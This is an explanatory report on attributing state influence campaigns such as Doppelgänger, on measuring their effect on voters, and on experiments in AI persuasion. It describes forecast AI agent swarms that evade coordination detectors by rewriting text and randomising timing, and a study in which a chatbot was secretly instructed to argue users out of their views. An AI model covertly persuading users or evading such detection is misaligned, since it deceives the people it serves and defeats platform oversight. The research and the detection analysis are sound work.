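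Smith and colleagues' examples show that technical clues can differ greatly in value. One is the website of the Foundation for Combating Repression, an organisation set up by the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, which spread a false story about Ukrainian children deported to Spain. Its owner had registered it privately with a large Russian company, put it on a server with about 1,700 other sites and used free security certificates. Smith and colleagues regard the combination as suspicious, although they concede that each feature also occurs on harmless sites. Combining such features adds little evidence if they commonly occur together, as they do on many small, cheap websites. In this case, most of the evidence comes from the known link to Prigozhin.

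After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, looked for replacement sites. It counted a domain only if it matched at least two technical indicators. These included the use of RT's own name servers, the machines that direct visitors to a website, and a shared Google Analytics number, which means the sites sent their visitor statistics to the same account. Unrelated websites would rarely share either, so two matches are persuasive evidence of a connection.

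DISARM, the main catalogue of behaviour, lists about 391 behaviours in a structure borrowed from cybersecurity. A tactic is a goal, such as misleading people about a battle. A technique is an action that serves it, such as passing off video game footage as news. A procedure is the detailed way a particular group does this, including the game settings it uses and the accounts that first share the clip. Techniques rarely identify anyone because many groups buy advertisements or invent journalists. Procedures can identify a group, but only until another group copies them. Doppelgänger sent stray visitors back to the real newspaper, which was distinctive, but anyone could have bought the software it used to do so.

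The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, combines these ideas in its method for studying FIMI. For each incident, its analysts record the observables (individual texts, videos and audio clips) and the techniques used to spread them in STIX, a data format that cybersecurity analysts use to share threat information. They can then group incidents into an "information manipulation set", a collection of tools, methods and resources that seem to come from one actor, even if that actor is unknown. This lets investigators follow a campaign for years before anyone attributes it. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* collects technical documents on the sets related to the Doppelganger campaign.

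In 2025 the service recorded about 43,000 observables on 19 platforms and mapped some 3,000 of the most frequently recurring channels. Official state channels made up 2.5% of these channels, state-controlled outlets 7% and state-linked channels 4.5%. The other 86% were "state-aligned", meaning that they behaved consistently with a state's aims but nobody had attributed them.

These figures are a poor guide to trends. According to EUvsDisinfo, the service's website on Russian disinformation, the previous report covered 505 incidents and some 38,000 channels in 2024, while the figures for 2025 were 540 incidents and 10,500 channels. Incidents therefore rose by 7% while channels fell by almost three quarters, more plausibly because the analysts changed what they collected than because the networks shrank. The platform figures have a similar problem, since 88% of the observables came from X,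 partly because, as the service acknowledges, X's data is easier to get.

Smith and colleagues also adapt a ten-step scale of state responsibility that the scholar Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks. The scale runs from states that forbid an attack and try to stop it, to states that carry it out with their own staff. The middle steps cover operations that a government encourages, shapes or coordinates without fully controlling them. The public evidence on Doppelgänger in 2022 might have supported "state-encouraged", but Gambashidze's notes support "state-ordered", the step at which a government directs an outside group to act for it. The distinction matters when governments choose a response, because a diplomatic protest may suit a state that merely tolerated a campaign, while sanctions on officials require evidence that they took part.

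### Likelihood and confidence

Readers often confuse two judgements in attribution statements. Likelihood is the chance that a claim is true, and confidence is the quality of the evidence behind that estimate. Suppose one analyst has ten independent records and another has a single informant who has been right 85% of the time. Both may conclude that SDA had an 85% chance of having run a certain website. The first analyst can be more confident in the estimate because no single new fact is likely to change it much, while the second would have to start again if they learned that the informant had lied.

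Without an agreed scale, readers supply their own numbers for words such as "unlikely". Britain's probability yardstick defines "unlikely" as 25–35% and "highly likely" as 80–90%. Smith and colleagues reproduce another scale, based on a 1964 proposal by the CIA analyst Sherman Kent, in which "unlikely" covers 20 to 39. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for analytic writing.

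They also line up several scales in one table, in which a score of 60 to 79 appears both as "likely" and as "high confidence". This makes it easier to move data between systems, but it merges likelihood with confidence. An analyst can be highly confident that something is improbable. For example, someone who has tested a fair die can be confident that the chance of a six is one in six, and more evidence will not raise that chance.

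Technology companies also differ in how they express certainty. OpenAI called the Russian origin of the Burke Institute accounts "very likely", which is a statement of likelihood. Anthropic used "high confidence", which describes the evidence, for the network it tied to Emirati officials. Readers cannot tell from these phrases which company was more certain.

A single rating can also hide differences in confidence between the parts of a claim. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a campaign's operators are in Russia at 95%, and the chance that they work for a particular Moscow company at 80%. The chance that they work for that company and also take orders from the Kremlin cannot be higher than 80%, and may be only 60%. A headline might report "high confidence" that the Kremlin ran the campaign when the evidence concerns only the operators' location. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting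 a range because a government's official account and its anonymous supporters rarely deserve the same rating.

### Who holds the evidence

No organisation could have built the whole Doppelgänger case by itself.

| Holder | What it can see | What the case would have lacked without it |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists and researchers | Public posts, advertisements and domain records | The early exposure, and the discovery that separate fake sites belonged together |
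| Social media platforms | Logins, linked accounts and payment cards | The advertising accounts behind pages such as "CNN California" |
| Registrars, server companies and email providers | Customer records, login addresses and cookies | The shared server, and the link between an SDA employee and a fake outlet |
| AI companies | Prompts, registration details and usage | The five OpenAI accounts, one of which led to 37 others |
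| Police and intelligence services | Seized files, interviews, informants and intercepts | SDA's documents and the notes from the Presidential Administration |

A platform sees only what happens on its own service. Smith and colleagues point out that platforms usually announce that they have removed a network without publishing the technical data behind the decision, so outsiders have to decide whether to trust the company. Researchers publish their reasoning, but they have had less data to work with since platforms restricted automated access in 2024 and 2025. A group repeating EU DisinfoLab's 2022 investigation today might not be able to map the Facebook pages as well.

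In July 2024, nearly two years after the campaign was first exposed, CORRECTIV's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024) traced the chain of servers that a browser passes through on its way to a fake article. Using Qurium's analysis, the German newsroom found that the campaign relied partly on German and other European companies. These companies held some useful records, and European authorities could have approached them. Identifying the companies took patience but required only public technical data.

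The organisations that hold the evidence can also cooperate less. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reported that the US federal government was working less closely with states and industry before the November midterm elections. If a platform no longer passes a suspicious account to the FBI, it may still delete the account, but nobody will ask the account's email provider about cookies. If the government no longer passes a tip to the platform, the company may never look. In both cases the public may see fewer attributions and could mistake this for fewer operations. Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, treats the threat reports of technology firms and independent monitors as a glimpse of how foreign tactics are changing, and these reports depend on what each organisation can still see. The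 EU has moved in the other direction, and in 2025 the EEAS opened a centre to turn its analysis into faster responses.

### When every message is different

For years, many fake accounts could be spotted because they repeated the same text. Graphika's *Summit Old, Summit New* describes a Twitter network in which groups of three to five accounts posted identical text. The accounts were created in May and June 2023, and many used stolen photographs or pictures of anime characters.

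Automated detectors look for similar patterns on a larger scale. They compare accounts by their wording, links and posting times, and estimate how often unconnected people would match so closely by chance. Suppose two people each post once every evening, at a random minute between 7 and 11 p.m. The chance that they choose the same minute is 1 in 240 on any one evening and about 1 in 800 billion on five evenings in a row, so a detector would link two accounts that did this. Analysts can then examine the clusters of linked accounts. But if software delays each post by a random interval and rewrites its text, the accounts no longer match in timing or wording.

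Language models make this rewriting easy. SDA planned to post 60,000 comments a month in France and Germany. A manual for another SDA campaign, aimed at Ukrainians, called for ten ready-made comments with each article. At that ratio, the company would have needed 6,000 articles a month to avoid repeating comments. A language model could write 60,000 different comments about a handful of articles.

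Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect groups of AI agents to make influence operations harder to detect. Each agent could keep a stable personality and memory, use its community's slang and post at irregular hours. The agents might share a goal but synchronise with a central system only occasionally, leaving investigators fewer shared commands to find. The paper is a forecast based on existing research and does not report such a network in operation.

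The campaigns that the EEAS detected in 2025 were much cruder. AI-related techniques appeared in 147 incidents, up from 41 the year before, but the texts often followed near-identical templates in several languages, and ordinary viewers could easily recognise many of the videos as fake. These findings suggest that similarity-based detectors still work against many operators. They don't show how many operators escaped, because the sample contains only detected campaigns, and careful campaigns are less likely to be detected.

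AI also weakens some contextual clues. In 2022 Alaphilippe and colleagues mocked French text that read like a badly dubbed film, a mistake a modern model would not make. Using a model would also spare operators translation invoices, 27 of which helped connect SDA to the fake Washington Post. But using a commercial model creates new records at the company that runs it, as SDA's associates found when they used OpenAI's. Operators who run a model on their own machines avoid both kinds of record.

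Other signals are harder to remove. Even if a campaign's accounts never repeat a sentence, they must still push the same story, attack the same person or promote the same website to serve its purpose. Schroeder and colleagues propose looking for such statistically unusual coordination, including groups of accounts whose positions drift together over time. Fake accounts also need phone numbers, servers and money. In 2025 European police arrested seven people and broke up a network behind 49 million fake accounts, which customers could use to hide their identities. An AI swarm would need similar suppliers unless it could register accounts without them, and the suppliers' records, payments and mistakes could give investigators evidence.

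Coordination alone does not prove deception. Trade unions, fan clubs and protest movements also get many people to post about one subject at once, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that attackers could train their agents to imitate such movements. They recommend that platforms run detectors continuously and submit to public audits, but they do not give the error rates needed to judge whether the idea works.

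When AI accounts are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly real users. Suppose AI runs 1,000 of a platform's million accounts, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the genuine accounts. It would flag 900 AI accounts and 9,990 genuine ones. If the platform deleted every flagged account, about 92% of those it removed would belong to real users.

If the platform acted only when a second test with the same error rates also flagged an account, it would catch 810 AI accounts and about 100 people, so 89% of the accounts caught would be AI accounts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue required two technical matches before linking a site to RT for the same reason. Requiring two matches works only if the tests' errors are independent. If one test flags people who write awkwardly in a second language and the other flags people who rely on translation software, both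 will often flag the same migrants.

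## How the effect of influence operations is measured

Identifying the people behind a campaign does not show whether it changed anyone's mind. Evidence of a campaign's effect is much scarcer than evidence of its activity. Intelligence agencies publish counts of hostile posts and accounts, and platforms sometimes estimate how many people could have seen them. But the main official reports on Russian election meddling in the United States and Britain contain no assessment of its effect on voters.

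### From output to behaviour

An influence campaign produces results in stages. Output is what the operators publish. Reach is the number of real people who see it, and engagement is how often they like, share or reply to it. Some of those who see it may then change a belief, and a few may change their behaviour, for example by voting differently.

Suppose operators publish 1,000 posts falsely claiming that a town's polling stations will close early. The posts reach 50,000 residents, and 500 of them share or reply to one. About 200 people believe the claim, and 20 of them don't vote as a result. A headline could accurately describe the campaign as 1,000 posts or 50,000 people reached, but its effect was to reduce turnout by 20 votes.

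| Stage | Usual figure | Who can supply it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Posts, accounts, websites | Intelligence services, researchers, platforms | Treating unseen posts as influence |
| Reach | People who saw the content | Platforms | Counting views as people |
| Engagement | Likes, shares, replies | Platforms, researchers | Including the campaign's own accounts |
| Belief | Changes in survey answers | Pollsters, academics | Crediting the campaign with changes that had other causes |
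| Behaviour | Votes, turnout, protests | Election authorities, academics | The same, with fewer cases to study |

Figures for the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company whose staff posed as Americans online around the 2016 election, show how easily these stages can be confused. Facebook estimated that 126 million users could have seen the company's content over about two years. Twitter reported 288 million views in two and a half months. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 32 million American Twitter users might have seen a Russian post during the eight months before the vote. The view count is the largest of the three because one person can account for many views. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) notes that the company posted more of its nine million tweets in Russian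 than in English, so even its total output is a poor measure of pressure on Americans.

Military planners draw a similar distinction when assessing their own campaigns. A measure of performance tracks whether a unit carried out its task, such as dropping 100,000 leaflets over enemy positions. A measure of effectiveness tracks whether the situation changed as the commander wanted, for example whether more enemy soldiers surrendered. For an influence operation, output and reach are measures of performance, while changes in belief and behaviour are measures of effectiveness. According to Nimmo, the US Army's manual on information operations devotes nine pages to assessing impact and emphasises measurable changes in behaviour.

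Outsiders find it harder to measure an operation's effect because they often don't know what the operators wanted. On 21 May 2016 the Internet Research Agency covertly organised two opposing rallies at an Islamic centre in Houston, and the invitation to one encouraged people to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo first thought the operation had succeeded and later doubted it. The operators may have been pleased that anyone turned up, or disappointed that there was no violence.

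The operators' own figures are not much better as evidence of effect. Former employees of the Internet Research Agency described an obsession with numbers, such as posts and comments per day, likes and retweets. A contractor paid to meet such targets can do so without persuading anyone. The Social Design Agency boasted that Doppelgänger had worried Western countries, but their governments were reacting to the discovery of the campaign. That reaction does not show that French or German voters believed the fake articles.

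A network can also produce its own engagement. Spamouflage Dragon, a pro-Chinese operation, ran hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. By 2020, investigators had found that all the reactions to its posts came from other accounts in the network. Someone who saw only the total likes and comments could have mistaken them for public interest.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who find a live campaign can't wait for a study of voters, so Nimmo proposed the Breakout Scale to let them compare campaigns quickly, using evidence that anyone can check. It ranks an operation by how far its message has spread from where the operators first planted it.

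| Category | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The message stays in one community on one platform | A Polish operation in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died out within hours |
| 2 | It spreads on one platform, or appears on several without spreading | Spamouflage Dragon |
| 3 | It spreads on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before newspapers covered it |
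| 4 | Mainstream media report it | A false Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup that Reuters briefly carried |
| 5 | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016 |

The Democratic Party leak passed through several of these categories. Russian military intelligence hacked the party's national committee, then invented a "hacktivist" who attracted followers online and offered the emails to journalists. WikiLeaks volunteered to publish later leaks because it had a bigger audience. The resignations of the party's chairwoman, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, and other senior staff after the release put the operation in Category Six.

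Those resignations were a real effect, but their cause is less simple than the category suggests. The US Intelligence Community's *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* (2017) found no evident forgeries in the WikiLeaks material. Party officials resigned over genuine emails. Russia caused the disclosure, but the scale cannot separate the effect of Russia's work from the effect of the emails' contents, which might have led to the same resignations if a disgruntled employee had released them.

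Category Six also includes operations that achieved very little. The Houston rallies qualify because one invitation encouraged people to bring weapons, even though few people came. Nimmo argues that an investigator who had found the plan beforehand would have needed to act at once. The scale is therefore better for deciding which campaign to look at first than for judging afterwards what it achieved. Nimmo describes it as an approximation of potential impact. A campaign's category can fall as well as rise, and by October 2019 the Internet Research Agency had gone from Category Six to limited spread on a single platform.

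The scale works less well for operations that don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, which draws on a 2025 Anthropic case involving fake personas for hire, points out that some operators want to build relationships and join communities. If a persona spent six months befriending 20 parliamentary aides and persuaded five of them, the operation would stay in the lowest categories until one of the aides acted on it, because nothing had gone viral. The paper proposes a framework that also covers individual conversations between people and AI, integration into communities and the information held inside models. That last category would include cases like the false accusation against James Talarico, which chatbots repeated to voters who asked about it.

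Other researchers have devised different measures, such as an index that scores the risk from individual hoaxes. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares six frameworks and finds that they use different words for impact, such as "effect", "degree" and "effectiveness". Two reports can therefore reach different conclusions about a campaign's impact if one describes how far it spread and the other describes whether it worked.

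### What governments publish

Taiwan's National Security Bureau, the island's top intelligence agency, publishes some of the most detailed counts of hostile activity. It recorded 45,590 fake accounts in 2025, up 62% from 28,216 in 2024, and 2.314 million pieces of disinformation, up 7% from 2.159 million, according to the Taipei Times (2026). It is unclear from the totals whether accounts rose faster because Beijing spread its work over more of them or because the bureau became better at finding them.

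The count then grew much faster. AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026) reports more than 2.5 million items in the first nine months of 2026, about 48% more than in the same period of 2025 and already above that year's total. The bureau accused China of using AI to gather polling data and candidates' policies to influence voters' preferences in the November local elections.

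It is unclear what the bureau counts as one item. English-language reports of its figures refer to "disinformation", "disputed or false" information or "controversial" messages, and a controversial message may be an opinion or a true statement. In May 2026 the bureau's director-general, Tsai Ming-yen, told lawmakers that the accounts his staff consider suspicious lack normal friend connections, post at set times and echo Chinese propaganda, the Taipei Times reported. The first two signs concern behaviour, but the third could also apply to a Taiwanese voter who sincerely agrees with Beijing.

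Many items are probably copies of the same story. In 2025 the bureau passed only about 3,200 items, roughly one in 700, to other government agencies for a response. For an official deciding what to rebut, the number of separate false claims and how many people saw each one would be more useful than the 2.3 million total.

Other Taiwanese figures measure different things. Before the 2026 vote, the government flagged nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta, the platform's owner, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). By 16 November, police had handled 251 cases of election disinformation, and judicial authorities were investigating 145 of them, which involved 193 Taiwanese suspects. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reports that a senior police official found it hard to say whether the material came from China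 because the people behind it hid their locations. Adding these cases to the bureau's figures would combine Chinese operations with domestic ones.

None of these totals measures how many Taiwanese saw the posts or changed their vote because of them. The bureau may have private estimates, but its public figures measure output, even where the accusation is about effect.

In 2017 the CIA, FBI and NSA had high confidence that Vladimir Putin ordered a campaign to influence the 2016 election, but they did not assess its impact on the outcome. They explained that their job is to study foreign actors' intentions, capabilities and actions, and that they don't analyse American political processes or public opinion. The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021) applies the same limit.

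This restraint is sensible in a democracy, because a secret service that studied voters' opinions and judged whether a president owed his victory to a foreign power would itself have great political influence. But it leaves a gap in what the government examines. The executive order that governed the 2020 review required the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security to evaluate any effect on election infrastructure and on the systems of parties and campaigns. The Treasury then had to impose sanctions for interference, but none of them had to find out whether voters had changed their minds.

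Tampering with a vote is easier to check than persuasion. The agencies judged that a foreign state would struggle to manipulate the 2020 count at scale without detection, partly because of post-election audits, but no audit can show how someone would have voted without foreign propaganda. The agencies still judged that greater public awareness had "probably helped counter" influence operations to some degree, though the published text gives no measure of what the operations would otherwise have achieved.

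In Britain, the dispute was about whether the government had looked for evidence of interference. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, a group of MPs and peers that oversees the intelligence agencies, concluded in *Russia* (2020) that the government "had not seen or sought evidence of successful interference" in British democratic processes. When the committee asked for written evidence, the security service MI5 initially sent six lines of text, according to the Chester Standard. The committee wanted the agencies to assess possible Russian interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. It pointed out that American agencies had produced an assessment within two months of their own election, PoliticsHome reported.

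The government refused to produce a British equivalent of the American assessment, saying it had seen no evidence of successful interference. That reply could not show that interference had failed if nobody had looked for such evidence. It also shifted attention from what Russia had attempted, which intelligence agencies are equipped to investigate, to whether Russia had succeeded, which the American assessment had deliberately left aside. A British assessment would probably have left it aside too. *British Government Failed to Investigate Russian Interference, U.K. Report Finds* (Setzer, 2020) notes that the committee did not try to measure success either.

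The same difficulty came up in *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), in which the European Court of Human Rights considered a complaint that Britain had failed to protect its elections from Russia. The judges decided that Britain's response fell within the wide discretion that states have, and stressed that the concrete impact of influence campaigns on voters and results is hard to assess. Strasbourg Observers (2026) explains that the applicants' status as victims depended partly on how intense the interference had been, so uncertainty about effects can make it harder for citizens to bring such a case.

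### Linking voters to their Twitter feeds

Eady and colleagues came closer than any government report to measuring persuasion in a real campaign. The polling firm YouGov had surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again before the November election, then asked them afterwards whether and how they had voted. With the respondents' permission, the researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts those people followed and searched them for tweets from accounts that Twitter had identified as foreign influence operations. This allowed them to compare each person's views before and after the campaign and estimate how much Russian material had appeared in that person's feed.

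Exposure was common but very uneven. About 63% of respondents had at least one Russian post in their feed, but 1% of them accounted for 70% of all exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Those who called themselves "strong Republicans" had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so much of the material reached people who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump.

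The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in respondents' positions on eight issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their vote. They estimated that exposure changed support for Trump by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78, which is consistent with no effect or a small effect in either direction. Experiments on ordinary political advertising usually find similarly small effects, and the researchers cite estimates of about 0.7 points for campaign videos and Facebook advertisements.

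A small effect could still matter in a close election. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, almost exactly the upper end of the interval, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The interval applies to Twitter users, who made up about 21% of American adults, and a voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes. If the true effect were 0.78 points, the margin would move by about 1.6 points among Twitter users and about 0.33 points among all adults, less than half of Trump's lead in Wisconsin. This assumes that Wisconsin was typical and that the campaign did not affect people outside Twitter.

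The study has other limits. The researchers knew which posts appeared in a person's feed, but not which ones the person read. They relied on Twitter's list of Russian accounts and could not check how the company had compiled it. They also could not assign exposure at random, so people with many Russian posts in their feeds may have differed from others in ways the surveys missed. The findings do not cover Facebook, Instagram or the leaked Democratic emails. The study is strong evidence against the idea that Russian tweets swung the election, but it cannot rule out an effect from the Russian campaign as a whole.

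The estimates also depend heavily on the small group who saw the most posts, and that group was mostly committed Republicans. Russian accounts that reached undecided voters might have had more influence, or just as little. The researchers warn against assuming that future campaigns will have the same result.

### Detecting a half-point shift

Few researchers have access to people's feeds, so the obvious alternative is to survey the public before and after a campaign. A campaign might, for example, move support for a candidate from 50% to 50.5%. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of reporting a shift when none occurred.

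To meet both requirements, the shift must be about 2.8 times the standard error, the typical random error in the difference between the two surveys. Near 50%, the standard error for two surveys of *n* people each is √(0.5/*n*). Setting the shift of 0.005 equal to 2.8 × √(0.5/*n*) gives *n* = 0.5 × (2.8/0.005)², or about 157,000 people in each survey.

| True shift near 50% | People needed in each survey |
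|---|---|
| 5 points | About 1,600 |
| 2 points | About 9,800 |
| 1 point | About 39,000 |
| 0.5 points | About 157,000 |

Detecting a shift in opinion half as large takes roughly four times as many respondents. Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each can reliably detect only a change of about six points or more, so finding no change is weak evidence that a campaign had no effect, and finding a small change is equally weak evidence that it worked.

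Interviewing the same people twice reduces the sample needed because each person's first answer is the baseline for their second. If 10% of respondents change their answer in either direction between the surveys, detecting a net shift of half a point takes about 31,000 people. Knowing who saw the campaign helps even more. If the campaign reached a tenth of voters and moved them by five points, the national shift would be half a point. Surveying only exposed people would take about 1,600 of them in each survey, a hundred times fewer than in a national sample. Platforms know who was exposed, but outside researchers usually don't.

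Even two perfect surveys of 157,000 people would show only that opinion had changed, not whether an influence operation had changed it. Voters may also have reacted to a scandal, a rise in prices or a debate held in the same month. Polling errors can also exceed half a point, for instance if one candidate's supporters become less willing to answer. Chen's *The Challenges Taiwan Faces in Cognitive Warfare* uses Taiwanese election polls from 2020 to 2023 to examine Chinese influence. The pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and large Chinese military exercises in those years could each have changed voters' views of Beijing too.

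To measure a campaign's effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. They could compare people who saw the campaign with similar people who did not. If support fell by five points in the first group and four in the second, the campaign might explain the one-point difference, provided that support would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. That assumption is risky because the groups may differ politically. In 2016, for example, Republicans saw far more of the Russian posts. Laboratory studies of AI persuasion avoid this problem by assigning messages at random, but people who have agreed to read a message may react differently from voters who scroll past it.

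Researchers could not ethically expose real voters to Russian propaganda as an experiment during an election. But they can sometimes make a similar comparison when a platform removes a network's accounts in one country weeks before it finds those in another. They could then check whether opinions in the two countries began to diverge after the first removal. The countries would still need to be similar, and the campaign large enough for its removal to have a measurable effect.

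### Exhaustion and distrust

Some writers think researchers have been measuring the wrong effect. Pîrlogeanu (2026) argues in *The Mechanism of Cognitive Warfare* that Russian campaigns on NATO's eastern flank mainly wear down people's ability to judge what is true, whether or not they accept any particular claim. In his account, people stay under stress because they see frequent, unpredictable signs of danger that they can do nothing about. He cites laboratory evidence that uncontrollable stress impairs the parts of the brain that support attention and working memory. He therefore expects studies of persuasion to find little effect, and regards the null result of Eady and colleagues as consistent with his view.

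That result is equally consistent with the campaign having had no effect. To support his theory, Pîrlogeanu needs evidence of the harm he describes. He acknowledges that he inferred the sequence from studies of individuals and that nobody has tested it on the populations concerned.

His example of Plauru, a Romanian village across the Danube from the Ukrainian port of Izmail, shows how hard such a test would be. Russian drones struck the port repeatedly in the summer of 2023. On 4 September Ukraine said drones had fallen on Romanian soil, and Romania denied it. Two days later its defence minister confirmed fragments had been found near the village. If residents slept badly and trusted their government less, the drones and the false denial could explain both. A fair test would have to compare places that faced similar physical danger but different amounts of Russian messaging.

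Researchers could also test people's judgement directly by showing them a mix of true and false news stories and asking which they believe. The invented figures below show why the test needs both kinds.

| | True stories believed | False stories believed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| The campaign makes its false claims more convincing | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
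| People distrust everything more | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| People are too exhausted to judge well | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

A survey limited to false stories would show the same 45% for persuasion and exhaustion. It would also make general distrust look like an improvement, because belief in false stories falls from 30% to 10% and the survey would miss the accompanying fall in belief in true stories. Pîrlogeanu's theory predicts something like the last row, with the gap narrowing as exposure to threatening messages increases. He also suspects that beyond some threshold the damage to civic life lasts after the pressure stops. Researchers could check this by testing the same people again months later, and a quick recovery would be evidence against it.

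Taiwanese experts argue that "fake support" for a candidate can do harm even if voters don't believe it, because it can make them suspicious of genuine enthusiasm as well. Chew describes Facebook posters that praised Puma Shen, the ruling party's candidate for mayor of Taipei, in exaggerated terms. A city councillor from another party implied that Shen's own campaign had paid for them. A survey of voting intentions might miss this distrust.

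Eady and colleagues also suggest that Russia's social media campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which gave them a reason to doubt the 2016 result. Researchers could test this by telling one randomly chosen group that 126 million people might have seen Russian posts, telling another how small a share of people's feeds those posts made up, and asking both how much they trust elections. If the first group trusted elections less, publishing reach figures without context would itself add to the distrust.

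People can lose trust for good reasons as well as because of manipulation. When their government reversed its account of the drones, residents of Plauru who came to trust official statements less were responding reasonably to evidence. Rushing and colleagues therefore propose measuring how well people's trust is calibrated, meaning whether they trust reliable sources more than unreliable ones. This is a better measure than the overall level of trust, but researchers would need an independent record of how often each source, including the government, had been right.

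## What experiments show about AI persuasion

More than 100,000 people have taken part in experiments on AI persuasion, in which researchers choose at random who talks to a persuasive chatbot. In most of these experiments, a chatbot arguing for one side of an issue shifts opinions by several points in about ten minutes, whereas political advertising typically changes vote choices by less than one point. The newest experiment found a much smaller effect when people used a chatbot more or less as they normally would.

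### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what would happen if a company secretly told its chatbot to change users' minds. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks. One group's assistant looked for natural openings, such as questions about jobs or personal finances, to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant, but at the end, people in one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

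The researchers expected nearly everyone in the first group to come across the hidden arguments, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and conversation suggestions to everyone's home page. Even so, four in ten people in that group never encountered the subject, and the assistant raised it in only about 3.4% of conversations.

The hidden arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In an imaginary referendum on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden arguments by 1 point (95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7).

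Low reach explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimated that the hidden arguments moved the opinions of people who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that had a similar hidden instruction to favour it, and their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations. Hidden persuasion can therefore work when people spend time on the subject, but few people do so unprompted.

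This design suits a company that controls a chatbot, or a state that can give such a company orders, better than it suits a foreign operation that runs fake personas. A persona doesn't have to wait for an opening, because it can join a group that is already arguing about politics. But people who seek out political arguments tend to have firmer opinions, and a persona that pushes too hard risks discovery. Users found even the restrained assistant in this experiment slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

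### One open conversation

Most researchers avoid the problem of reach by paying people to discuss a chosen subject. The largest such study is Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

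Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI models could change voters' opinions of candidates before the 2024 American presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Lin's team ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, the effect was larger among people who initially opposed the candidate. One of the researchers, Gabriela Czarnek, told Science in Poland that the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 2.3 points and the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9. These effects are roughly four times those of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns.

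In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against skilled people. The 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI average.

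| Experiment | What people rated | Effect straight afterwards | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement with a policy | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% after one month, for GPT-4o |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 (US) | Preference between two candidates | 2.3 to 3.9 points among opponents | About a third after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Agreement with a policy | 12.9 points among people who returned for the follow-up | 1.9 points after a median of ten months |

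The effect was much smaller for presidential candidates than for policies, probably because most voters had already made up their minds about Harris and Trump. Lin's team found a double-digit shift on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Analysts should therefore not apply a figure from an obscure policy question to a presidential race.

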